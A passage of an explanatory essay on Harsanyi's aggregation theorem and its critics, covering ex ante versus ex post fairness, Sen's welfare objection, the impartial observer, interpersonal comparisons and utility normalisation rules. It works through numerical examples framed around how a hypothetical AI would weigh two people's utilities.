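The theorem also becomes harder to apply when the description of an outcome includes how it was reached. The theorem assumes that the AI ranks every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields "Ann wins after a fair toss" for certain. But if Ann was certain to win, the toss was not fair, so the AI would need a preference about a self-contradictory option. And if a designer can redescribe the outcomes whenever an AI seems to violate independence, the axiom no longer excludes anything. Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes are genuine and how much they matter. Fleurbaey would prefer an explicit method for this but left it to future research. *Accounting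 for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) took up that work.

Also, the chance itself may have no value. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) contrasts two explanations of why lotteries are fair. On the "prophylactic" view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism. On the "distributive" view, it is fair because it gives each person an equal share of something valuable, a chance of the good. If only the prophylactic view is correct, an AI that everyone knows to be impartial has no reason to prefer the toss to X.

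### Equal chances and unequal results

Harsanyi advised anyone who found the weighted sum insufficiently egalitarian to keep expected utility theory and reject the Pareto premise, which he called the individualism postulate. He thought this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns. A second group of critics accepts the advice but disagrees with him about that consequence. Their objection starts from two lotteries that depend on the same coin toss.

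| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| One winner | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

Each person has an even chance of 1 or 0 in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference requires the AI to be indifferent between them. The fruit proof relied on the same kind of swap. But Ann and Bob are certain to end up equal in the first lottery and unequal in the second, which gives an egalitarian a reason to prefer the first. The second lottery is the coin toss Diamond wanted, because it gives Ann and Bob equal chances, but these critics are concerned with what people have after the coin lands.

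The first lottery is less appealing if 0 stands for a catastrophe, because it might harm everyone. Fleurbaey suspects that people who put avoiding a shared disaster above everything else are worrying about future generations. His population already includes everyone relevant, including those generations, so he sees no further reason to avoid such a disaster.

Neither Ann nor Bob cares about the difference between the lotteries, so an AI would need some other reason to care about it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve try to provide one with a story about two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. She has two medicines and can use only one. The first leaves both children considerably impaired, with a utility of 0.8 each. The second leaves one child fully sighted, with a utility of 1, and the other severely impaired, with a utility of 0.65, and each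 child has an equal chance of being the one with full sight. The second medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825, so ex ante Pareto requires Teresa to choose it.

But suppose Teresa knew which child would do badly. As an egalitarian, she would choose the first medicine, because raising the worse-off child from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more to her than raising the other from 0.8 to 1. She would make this choice whichever child it was, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine even without knowing. Each child's guardian prefers the second medicine only because they don't know which child would do badly, and that child's guardian would object to it if they knew.

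A utilitarian can reject the argument at the start. With full information, the second medicine still has the higher total, 1.65 against 1.6, so a utilitarian Teresa would choose it in either case. The argument is therefore aimed at people who already care about equality when there is no risk, and its conclusion is that they cannot consistently accept ex ante Pareto.

The case is harder if Adam and Bill are adults who both ask for the second medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa would violate their autonomy by refusing, because the medicine is hers to give and their request rests on incomplete information. But they allow that an agent whom Adam and Bill have each appointed to pursue their expected interests may have good reason to do what both want. A public official also has a duty of distributive justice, and so may have reason to choose differently. The designers of an AI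 sovereign would have to decide whether it acts as its citizens' agent or as a public official.

### How far to restrict ex ante Pareto

Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish ex ante Pareto from ex post Pareto, which concerns people's preferences after the uncertainty is over. The critics keep the ex post principle and part of the ex ante one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument does not apply when only one person's interests are at stake or when everyone is sure to share the same fate, because Teresa then cannot tell what she would choose with full information.

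Fleurbaey's own proposal respects unanimous preferences about gambles in which everyone ends up equally well off. For each outcome, the AI finds the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. It then maximises the expected value of that level. One way to calculate the level is to average the square roots of people's utilities and square the result. The average is 0.5 for both X and Y, so each has a level of 0.25, and the toss has an expected level of 0.25 too. Policy Z has a level of 0.4, so the AI imposes Z, although Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss.

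An AI that added the square roots would also impose Z. But the two rules differ when Ann and Bob can share a gamble. Fleurbaey's AI scores the both-or-neither lottery at 0.5 and prefers it to Z, as Ann and Bob do. The AI that adds square roots still prefers Z, so it denies them a gamble that cannot create inequality.

Fleurbaey's rule has a problem when only one of them takes a risk. Where the table gives two figures, a coin toss decides between them.

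| | Ann | Bob | Score under Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ann gambles alone | 1 or 0 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Both share a gamble | 0.73 or 0.23 | 0.73 or 0.23 | 0.48 |

Ann would rather gamble alone, since this raises her expected utility from 0.49 to 0.5, and Bob is unaffected. The AI still refuses to let her. Suppose we change its ranking so that it lets her gamble. It must still rank no gamble above the shared gamble, which both people like less, so it now ranks Ann's gamble above the shared one. It does so even though an AI with this much concern for equality prefers the shared gamble's outcome whether the coin lands heads or tails. On heads, Ann's gamble gives her 1 and Bob 0.49, while the shared gamble gives each of them 0.73. On tails, Ann's gamble gives her 0 and Bob 0.49, while the shared gamble gives each of them 0.23.

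Fleurbaey proves that the problem is general. Suppose an AI lets any group share a gamble that all its members prefer, as long as the gamble does not change anyone else's utility. Suppose also that it never prefers one lottery to another if it would prefer the second whatever happened. The AI must then favour the lottery with the higher weighted sum of expected utilities. This is a serious difficulty for egalitarians because the premises are much weaker than Harsanyi's.

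It also has a strange consequence for any egalitarian AI that follows Fleurbaey's rule. The people whose utilities are certain include everyone who has died, so whether the AI lets Ann gamble could depend on how well off past generations were. Leaving the dead out solves this, but the ranking of policies might then change merely because someone has died. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, a 2013 article, finds that the utilities of the dead make no difference only under utilitarianism or a special multiplicative version of the rule. The multiplicative version permits any degree of concern for equality, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

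### What an egalitarian has to give up

An AI cannot satisfy Harsanyi's premises and also meet all the demands of Diamond and the later critics. The table scores four options from this section under three of the rules.

| | Sum of utilities | Lower expected utility | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: Ann gets the medicine | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Toss between X and Y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
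| Z: 0.4 each for certain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The AI that adds utilities satisfies expected utility theory and ex ante Pareto, but it is indifferent between the first three options. The AI that ranks options by the lower expected utility satisfies ex ante Pareto and prefers the toss to X, but it violates expected utility theory. Fleurbaey's AI satisfies expected utility theory and cares about unequal results, so it has to violate ex ante Pareto, as it does when it chooses Z over the toss.

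In *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, Mennen asks whether equality matters enough to risk a choice that all of humanity opposes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would answer that this kind of unanimity should carry little weight, because Ann and Bob stop agreeing about the toss once the coin lands.

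## Whether the sum measures welfare: the dispute from 1976

Egalitarians reject one of Harsanyi's premises, but the objection Sen raised in 1976 applies even if all of them are true. An AI that obeys the premises ranks options by a weighted sum of people's vNM utilities, whereas a utilitarian wants a ranking by total well-being, meaning how good people's lives are for them. A vNM utility represents a person's preferences over lotteries, and Sen saw no reason to assume that it also measures her well-being. Weymark developed the argument in 1991, and Greaves describes it as apparently the dominant view of the theorem.

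### Sen's objection

Ann considers the library exactly as good as a 70% chance of the park, so her utility for the library is 0.7, but the library may give her only 49% of the park's benefit. She may be so cautious that she prefers this smaller benefit to a gamble on the park at any odds below 70%. Someone less cautious, who did get 70% of the benefit, might make the same choices among lotteries, and an AI with only those choices as data could not tell the two people apart.

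Sen accepted that vNM numbers matter for predicting choices under uncertainty, but he denied that anyone must use them to discuss welfare. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) also quotes his 1977 verdict that Harsanyi's theorem does not yield utilitarianism as such, "only linearity".

Weymark added that even the linearity depends on a choice of numbers. Ann's preferences only rank lotteries, and any numbers that put the lotteries in the same order represent those preferences. Suppose we square each lottery's expected utility for Ann. An even chance of the park or the car park now has the number 0.25 instead of 0.5, but the order of the lotteries stays the same. Squaring the utilities of the outcomes before averaging them would change the order. If we also square Bob's expected utilities, an AI that used to add up expected utilities now ranks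 lotteries by the sum of the square roots of the new numbers. The formula is no longer a plain sum, although the AI's choices and everyone's preferences are unchanged. Weymark concluded that the shape of the formula has no ethical significance.

### Caution and inequality

The objection matters because an AI that maximizes the sum of utilities can prefer a different policy from one that maximizes the sum of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a case in which each person's vNM utility is the square root of her well-being.

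| | Ann's well-being | Bob's well-being | Total well-being | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal policy | 5 | 5 | 10 | 4.47 |
| Unequal policy | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

A utilitarian is indifferent between the policies, but an AI that adds up vNM utilities with equal weights prefers the equal policy. Raising someone's well-being from 0 to 5 adds 2.24 to the sum, while raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93. The AI therefore satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises while giving priority to people who are badly off, a view that the philosopher Derek Parfit named *prioritarianism*.

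The AI in the earlier example violated Harsanyi's conditions because it added the square roots of people's vNM utilities, and so overruled Ann and Bob when they both wanted to gamble. Here the square roots are part of Ann's and Bob's own preferences, so the AI agrees with them. Each would rather have a well-being of 5 for certain, with a utility of 2.24, than an even chance of 10 or 0, with an expected utility of 1.58.

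Ann is so cautious that she would accept a certain well-being of 2.5 instead of that gamble, since the square root of 2.5 is also 1.58. The AI is equally willing to give up well-being for equality. It is indifferent between giving Ann and Bob 2.5 each and giving one of them 10 and the other nothing, although the first policy produces half the total well-being. If utility were instead the square of well-being, Ann and Bob would favor risk, and the AI would prefer giving one of them 10 and the other nothing to giving them 5 each, by 100 to 50. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this link between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality makes the theorem important even if Sen is right.

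The example assumes that utility depends on well-being in the same way for Ann and Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this from a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Suppose that Ann at 5 and Bob at 10 is as good as Ann at 10 and Bob at 5. With the weights built into the utility scales,

*U*(Ann at 5) + *U*(Bob at 10) = *U*(Ann at 10) + *U*(Bob at 5).

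The step from 5 to 10 therefore adds the same amount to Ann's utility as to Bob's. The same is true of any other step, so the two scales can differ only by a constant.

But Ann and Bob must then have the same attitude to risks with their well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is not credible. Suppose that Ann's utility is the square root of her well-being, while Bob's utility equals his. Raising Bob's well-being from 0 to 5 adds as much to his utility as raising it from 5 to 10, but for Ann the first increase adds more than twice as much as the second. No pair of weights can make both of Ann's increases count the same as Bob's. An AI that respects both people's preferences about risk will therefore sometimes rank outcomes differently depending on which of them has the higher well-being.

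### Bernoulli's hypothesis

If utility rises in a straight line with well-being, the weighted sum of utilities is a weighted sum of well-being. Broome named a principle that would guarantee this *Bernoulli's hypothesis*, after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. According to this hypothesis, one lottery is at least as good for a person as another if and only if it gives her at least as much expected well-being. Her well-being is then a vNM utility for the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for her. Any two vNM scales for the same ranking differ only in their zero and unit, so any vNM utility for that ranking rises in a straight line with her well-being.

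The hypothesis allows for caution about money but not about well-being itself. A woman may refuse to stake her savings because her first $1,000 would improve her life more than her tenth. But if her life will contain 50 units of well-being, a coin toss that would either double this or reduce it to zero is exactly as good for her as no toss. Broome himself found this implausible at first sight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. Given impartiality and the premises of the theorem, everyone must have the same attitude to risks with well-being, and neutrality is the natural candidate because it favours neither caution nor daring. This is a reason to prefer neutrality to some arbitrary degree of caution, but not a strong one, because a population whose members are all mildly cautious to the same degree also satisfies every premise, and it isn't obvious that they would be making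 a mistake.

An AI that works from people's actual preferences faces another difficulty. Bernoulli's hypothesis is about what is good for people, and Ann may refuse the coin toss however good it is for her. The AI must then choose between her preferences and her expected well-being. If it follows her preferences, the sum it maximizes may not measure welfare, as Sen objected. If it follows her expected well-being, the Pareto premise no longer guarantees that the AI will do what everyone wants.

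### Whether well-being has a scale of its own

Harsanyi answered Sen in 1977 without conceding that there was a gap. He argued that if the right policy maximises a weighted sum of vNM utilities, then refusing to call those utilities "welfare" only disguises that we are utilitarians. He called Sen's proposal a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen had already written an imaginary conversation in which a character who seems to stand for Sen explains that his welfare numbers come from introspection.

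Greaves thinks that Harsanyi did not grasp Sen's point and was right not to. The dispute may have arisen because Harsanyi expected every quantity to come with a way of measuring it, while Sen was content with intuition. Greaves rejects both standards. The first is too strict, since it would rule out "mass" in Newton's physics, which nobody can define by measurement without using other theoretical terms such as "force". The second is too lenient, since it would treat whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg" as a real question if someone claimed to detect blorgness by introspection.

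Greaves's own explanation starts with an analogy to cubic boxes. Everyone can tell which of two boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the side length, twice the area of a face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage leaves open which. She suggests that "well-being" was like this before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but the meaning of the word did not determine how much better. If so, Harsanyi had no existing scale to get wrong. He picked one of several permissible meanings, much as a physics textbook writer may stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had made a similar comparison with temperature, which was only an ordering until thermometry gave it a scale.

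The reply is weaker if another scale has a better claim to the name. Greaves finds it surprisingly hard to specify one that doesn't depend on vNM utility, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list several attempts. Some equate well-being with pleasure and measure it by counting the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice, or by a physical quantity such as the rate at which certain neurons fire. Another method, the *time trade-off*, measures how good a condition is by how many years in it are as good as one year in a better condition. Health economists use a version of this method. It assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, which would be false if, for example, each extra year mattered less than the one before.

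The time trade-off can give a different value from vNM utility. Suppose Ann and Bob each value four years with a certain illness the same as one year of good health. On the time trade-off scale, the illness has a value of 0.25, good health 1 and a neutral condition 0. But suppose each is also indifferent between the illness for certain and an even chance of good health or the neutral condition, so that the vNM utility of the illness is 0.5. A policy that leaves both people ill has a total of 0.5 on the first scale and 1 on the second. A policy of tossing a coin to decide which of them will be healthy, leaving the other in the neutral condition, has a total of 1 on both scales.

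Ann and Bob are each indifferent between the policies, so Pareto indifference requires the AI to be indifferent too, but an AI that added up the time trade-off values would choose the coin toss. The premises therefore determine which numbers belong in the sum, whatever we decide to call "well-being". If Greaves is right, a utilitarian and a prioritarian could describe the same AI in different words without disagreeing about anything it should do. But the designers still cannot add up a measure of well-being from a happiness survey, a brain scan or a health index without first finding out how it relates to each person's preferences over lotteries.

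### A utilitarian who has to take risks

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent concept of well-being and try to meet it. They imagine an observer who is a utilitarian in the old sense of Bentham and Edgeworth. This observer already has a well-being number for each person in each outcome, can compare the numbers between people, and ranks outcomes by their plain sum. The observer has no view yet about lotteries. Their theorem has six assumptions:

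1. The outcomes are ways of distributing goods, and it is possible to move between any two of them gradually.
2. Each person's preferences over lotteries obey the vNM axioms and change smoothly with the outcomes.
3. Each person's well-being also changes smoothly with the outcomes.
4. People's levels of well-being can vary independently of one another.
5. Each person's well-being numbers put the outcomes in the same order as her preferences do.
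6. The utilitarian observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries in a way that obeys the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference.

The fifth assumption is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only the order of outcomes without risk. Under that assumption alone, well-being could be the square of vNM utility, or any other quantity that rises with it. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove from all six assumptions that each person's well-being is a vNM utility, with some choice of zero and unit. Any other decision maker who satisfies Harsanyi's premises must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of well-being.

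Two people, Ann and Bob, are enough to show the idea of the proof. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's extended ranking follows a weighted sum of their vNM utilities. On outcomes without risk, it also follows total well-being. If one unit of well-being moves from Ann to Bob, the total stays the same, so Ann's loss of weighted utility must equal Bob's gain. Ann's loss can depend only on her starting level, and Bob's gain only on his. Since the loss and gain are equal for every combination of starting levels, neither can depend on the starting level. For each person, every unit of well-being is therefore worth the same amount of vNM utility.

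The square-root case shows how much the argument relies on the sixth assumption. The utilitarian observer considers (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) equally good. By the independence axiom, a coin toss between the first two is just as good as (5, 5). But Ann and Bob are each indifferent between that toss and a guaranteed well-being of 2.5. By Pareto indifference, the toss is therefore as good as (2.5, 2.5), which would make (2.5, 2.5) as good as (5, 5). But the observer ranks (5, 5) higher, because its total is 10 rather than 5. So if Ann and Bob are cautious in this way, the sixth assumption is false.

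Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that Harsanyi imposes the vNM axioms and the Pareto principle on every social observer, so he could hardly exempt a utilitarian one, and that the objection they take from Sen does not question those conditions. This is a fair answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it doesn't prove that people are neutral towards risks with their well-being. Anyone convinced that Ann is cautious can instead conclude that a classical utilitarian has to violate either expected utility theory or the Pareto principle. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's critique, not to have justified utilitarianism. They also note that the weights may be unequal, which they count as a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

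This form of the theorem does not apply to the town plot, because there is no gradual path from a park to a library. A second version defines the utilitarian ranking on lotteries from the start and can handle separate options. Its main requirement on people's preferences is independent prospects, which Ann and Bob satisfy.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The utilitarian observer in this theorem starts with comparable well-being numbers, and an AI's designers would need a source for them. Harsanyi thought that a rational decision maker cannot, in practice, avoid comparing different people's well-being. An AI that prefers the library to both the park and the car park acts as if Bob's weight were between 0.5 and 1.75 times Ann's, even if no one ever discussed those weights.

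But an AI that gives Bob a millionth of Ann's weight also acts as if it had compared their utilities, so consistency alone doesn't make a comparison reasonable. Harsanyi therefore required impartiality as well. His *impartial observer theorem*, first published in 1953, describes one way to achieve it. An observer has to choose a policy for a group without knowing which member she will be, and has an equal chance of being each one. She obeys expected utility theory and a *principle of acceptance*: if she knew that she would be Ann, with Ann's tastes and other traits, she would rank all lotteries as Ann does. On this view, a policy is better if the observer would prefer it.

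In the town plot example, the observer needs a single utility scale for all the positions she might end up in, such as "being Ann when the town builds the park". The principle of acceptance fixes part of this scale. For Ann, the library is seven tenths of the way from the car park to the park, so the observer must also place being Ann with the library seven tenths of the way from being Ann with the car park to being Ann with the park. She still has to decide where the top and bottom of Ann's scale go on her own. Suppose she puts being Ann with the park at 0.9 and being Ann with the car park at 0.5. Being Ann with the library is then worth 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.78. The table gives her figures for all the positions and those of a second observer who imagines the two lives differently.

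| | First observer, as Ann | First observer, as Bob | Average | Second observer, as Ann | Second observer, as Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Library | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Car park | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Because the chances are equal, each observer's expected utility is the unweighted average of her figures for Ann and Bob, and in this sense the two residents have equal weights. But each observer has rescaled the residents' original utilities, which ran from 0 to 1, to fit her own scale. The first observer places Ann's best and worst options 0.4 apart and Bob's 0.6 apart, so she gives Bob's original utilities 1.5 times the weight of Ann's and chooses the library. The second observer places them 0.2 and 0.8 apart, so she gives Bob's original utilities four times the weight of Ann's and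 chooses the car park.

John Rawls later made the idea of choosing without knowing one's place in society famous, but he denied that the chooser may use probabilities. His chooser picks the policy whose worst position is least bad. Under this rule, both observers would choose the library, since their lowest figures for it, 0.56 and 0.54, are higher than their lowest figures for either alternative.

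The impartial observer does not resolve the earlier objections. Diamond wanted a coin toss to decide who gets a single dose of medicine, but an observer with an equal chance of being Ann or Bob already has a 50% chance of the medicine if it goes to Ann, so the toss does not improve the observer's chances. Sen's objection also still applies. If everyone's utility is the square root of their well-being, and the observer's scale preserves this, the observer prefers well-being levels of (5, 5) to (10, 0), because the first gives a utility of 2.24 and the second an average of only 1.58. In 1986 Sen described the impartial observer theorem as being about utilitarianism "in a rather limited sense".

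### When observers disagree

In 1977 Harsanyi gave a more precise account of the observer's preferences. These *extended preferences* rank combinations of an outcome and a person's subjective circumstances, such as having Bob's tastes and getting the car park. They let the observer compare being Ann with the park to being Bob with the car park, which neither Ann's nor Bob's own preferences do. She can also decide what chance of being one she would accept in place of being the other.

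The two observers in the table are both rational and impartial, and both accept Ann's preferences when they imagine being Ann and Bob's when they imagine being Bob. They still choose different buildings. One may be especially moved by Bob's difficulty in getting to work without a car, and the other by Ann's lack of a garden. We cannot tell from Harsanyi's conditions which of them has imagined the two lives correctly.

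Fully understanding how Ann and Bob came to have their tastes would remove only some of the observers' disagreements about how to place the two scales, though a defender could say it would remove them all. Two people can both understand exactly why a monk loves silence and a climber loves danger, and one can still prefer the monk's life for reasons the other rejects.

An AI could ask many people to act as the observer and average their answers. Averaging the two observers gives the park 0.45, the library 0.615 and the car park 0.65, so the AI would build the car park. But the observers' utilities also have arbitrary units. If we divide all the second observer's figures by 10, which doesn't change her preferences, the averages become about 0.29, 0.36 and 0.36, with the library slightly ahead. To combine the observers' answers, the AI must already be able to compare different people's utilities,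 which is the problem it was using the observers to solve.

### Whether the theorem needs comparisons

If imagination doesn't settle the comparisons, the aggregation theorem may already contain them. Broome, Jeffrey and Nebel gave three incompatible answers about whether it does. Which answer is right affects what kind of data an AI should use to learn weights, but people's own choices among lotteries aren't sufficient under any of them.

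Broome says "it is simply an assumption of the theorem" that interpersonal comparisons are possible. The assumption plausibly enters through the AI's complete ranking, which has to cover choices in which Ann gains and Bob loses. It is hard to see what that ranking could be based on if there were no fact about whose gain was larger. An AI that took this view would need evidence about the size of people's gains before it could apply the theorem. But Broome also thinks that when we judge that one person's benefit counts for more than another's, we are partly determining which benefit is greater. In that case the evidence would have to include ethical judgements, because psychological data alone could not establish whose gain was larger.

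Jeffrey thought that we can derive comparisons between people from the theorem. If we know everyone's preferences and have a social ranking that we judge to be fair, we can calculate the weights. Suppose that a town council is exactly indifferent between the library and the car park. If *a* is Ann's weight and *b* is Bob's, then 0.7*a* + 0.6*b* = *b*, so Bob's weight is 1.75 times Ann's. With two people, one such judgement is enough to fix the ratio of their weights. An AI could in principle estimate weights for a large population in the same way, from the decisions of courts, parliaments and health services.

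The difficulty is in the words "judged to be fair". If the council has neglected Bob's neighbourhood for years, it may instead be indifferent between the library and the park, which implies that Bob has half of Ann's weight. An AI that learned from the council's record would copy the neglect and describe it as a comparison of utilities. The calculation also assumes a ranking that obeys the vNM axioms, but real councils make inconsistent decisions.

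Even a fair ranking determines people's weights only after we choose a scale for each person's utility. Karni and Weymark (2024) make this point in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* against economists who hold that a social observer's choices reveal comparisons of utility. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 10, his weight falls from 1.75 times Ann's to 0.175 times Ann's, although the council's judgement is the same. We can't interpret either figure as a measure of how much Bob gains without an argument for a particular scale.

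d’Aspremont and Mongin find a more formal kind of comparison in the axioms. They consider a rule that ranks lists of utilities directly, with one number per person, and prove that such a rule satisfies independence exactly when certain changes never affect its ranking. The changes consist of multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number and then adding a constant to each person's, which may differ from person to person. They never affect whether Ann's gain is larger or smaller than Bob's, so the rule is free to use that information. But d'Aspremont and Mongin recognise that this may be only a necessary condition for genuine comparisons. A rule that added Ann's temperature in degrees to Bob's weight in kilograms would also pass the test.

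The third answer is Nebel's, in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* (2022). He agrees with Harsanyi that the theorem neither assumes nor produces interpersonal comparisons, and he explains this by saying that the weights have units. A courier might charge £2 per kilogram and £3 per metre for a parcel. The courier adds the two charges without adding kilograms to metres, and the price list doesn't imply that a kilogram is larger or smaller than a metre. In the same way, Ann's weight could be an amount of social value per unit of Ann's well-being, and Bob's an amount per unit of Bob's. Multiplying each person's well-being by their weight gives an amount of social value, so the AI can add the results even if Ann's well-being and Bob's are as different as mass and length.

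This makes sense of a weighted sum without comparisons, but it also makes "equal weights" meaningless. If well-being really is incomparable, an AI can still have definite weights for Ann and Bob, but no fact about their well-being could show that it treats them equally. More data about them would not help the AI find the correct weights either, because the weights would express an ethical view about how to trade one person's good against another's. The designers would have to supply that view or decide whose view the AI should learn.

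Weymark, who did much to press Sen's objection, now accepts that a choice of this kind is necessary. He and Karni measure the strength of a person's preferences on a vNM scale that runs from her worst option to her best. They assume, as an explicitly normative judgement, that equal differences on these scales are equal gains. They therefore treat everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if people's capacities differ. They defend the assumption by quoting the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

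## Putting utilities on a common scale: rules from 1999 to 2026

A *normalisation* is a rule that fixes the unit of each person's utility so that the utilities can be added. The worst-to-best scale that Karni and Weymark use is one such rule. Designers who built it into an AI would not have to judge whether Ann or Bob gains more from each policy, because the rule derives everyone's weight from their preferences over lotteries. But there are many possible rules, and the policy with the highest total utility often depends on which one is used.

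### From worst to best

*Range normalisation* assigns a utility of 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Economists call the rule of maximising the sum of these utilities *relative utilitarianism*. In the town plot example, both residents' utilities already ran from 0 to 1, so the AI that chose the library, which had a total of 1.3, was following this rule. Four new policies make it easier to compare this rule with others.

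| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Q | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Policy R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy S | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A relative utilitarian AI chooses Q. The choice is between P and Q, because S is the worst policy for both Ann and Bob, and Ann prefers Q to R while Bob is indifferent between them. Moving from Q to P raises Ann's utility by 0.9 and lowers Bob's by 1, so an AI that adds weighted utilities chooses P if Bob's weight is below 0.9 times Ann's, and Q if it is above.

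The best-known argument for range normalisation starts from the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1950 that no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking meets a short list of reasonable conditions. One of them is the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In its usual form, it allows the social ranking of two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. (It has nothing to do with the independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

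Arrow's condition prevents a rule from using strength of preference. If an AI knows only that Ann prefers P to Q and Bob prefers Q to P, it can't tell which of them cares more. Knowing that Ann finds Q only as good as a 10% chance of P and a 90% chance of S would help, but the condition excludes that fact because it involves a third option. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by letting the social ranking respond to changes in the intensity of preferences. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

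Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, restate the central axiom of that proof. They call an option *redundant* if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every person. For example, a policy worth 0.5 to both Ann and Bob is redundant, because a coin toss between P and R is also worth 0.5 to each. The axiom says that if all the options outside some set are redundant, people's preferences about them must not affect the ranking inside the set. Peitler and Schlag also note that the theorem does not cover populations in which some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences.

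Karni and Weymark need only one set of preferences to reach the same rule. They measure the strength of a person's preference between two options by how much her chance of getting her best outcome, instead of her worst, would have to increase to make her as well off as under the option she prefers. They then add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises. If Ann prefers one lottery, Bob prefers the other with equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, the AI must be indifferent too.

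The proof uses Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the AI ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the AI switches from Ann's preferred lottery to Bob's, and both preferences have strength *d*, the sum changes by *d* times Bob's weight minus *d* times Ann's weight. The AI is indifferent between the two lotteries, so this change is zero and the weights are equal. In the example, P and R are one such pair. The independent prospects condition guarantees that a pair like this exists for any two people in a larger population.

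The case for the rule depends on whether the 0–1 scale fairly measures the strength of preferences. Suppose the choice of policy determines whether Ann gets life-saving surgery and whether the council paints a bridge green, and Bob cares only about the bridge's colour. If no other options are considered, the rule treats Ann's preference for living and Bob's preference for green as equally strong.

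### Equal variance

In 1970 Sen objected that other rules are just as symmetrical as the 0–1 scale. One such rule sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes her utilities for all the options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) studies six rules of this kind, mainly for a similar problem in ethics. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might average the theories' verdicts, giving more weight to the likelier theories, but each theory's scale of better and worse has its own arbitrary unit. The rules work the same way for theories as for people.

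They tentatively favour *variance normalisation*, which scales each person's utilities so that their variance over the options (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. This means dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. Ann's utilities for the four policies have a mean of 0.275, a variance of about 0.177 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. Bob's have a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After the division, P's total is about 2.38 and Q's is about 2.24, so the AI now chooses P.

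Bob loses influence because his utilities are as spread out as a range of 1 allows, with two policies at the top and two at the bottom. Ann strongly favours one policy and has little preference among the other three. The table shows the effect of all six rules. Each rule divides a person's utilities by some measure of their spread, so Bob's weight relative to Ann's is her spread divided by his.

| Quantity that the rule makes equal | Ann | Bob | Bob's weight ÷ Ann's | Choice |
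|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range normalisation) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Q |
| Average minus worst (Sen's suggestion) | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.55 | P |
| Best minus average | 0.725 | 0.5 | 1.45 | Q |
| Standard deviation (variance normalisation) | 0.42 | 0.5 | 0.84 | P |
| Average distance from the median | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.55 | P |
| Average difference between two options | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.78 | P |

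MacAskill and colleagues defend variance normalisation as the best way to give every person or theory an "equal say". They make this idea precise in two ways. With reasonable further assumptions, the first can lead to variance normalisation, range normalisation or the rule based on the median, and the second can lead to variance normalisation or the rule based on average differences. Only variance normalisation can follow from both, and they think it follows from the most natural assumptions in each case.

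With two people, variance normalisation gives each an equal say in the sense that the total scores of the four policies correlate equally with each person's utilities. Here both correlations are 0.48. Under range normalisation, the correlation is 0.61 with Bob's utilities but only 0.34 with Ann's, so the AI's ranking looks much more like Bob's. In a larger population, the correlations under variance normalisation need not be equal, because the total would still match a person's utilities more closely if many others shared their tastes.

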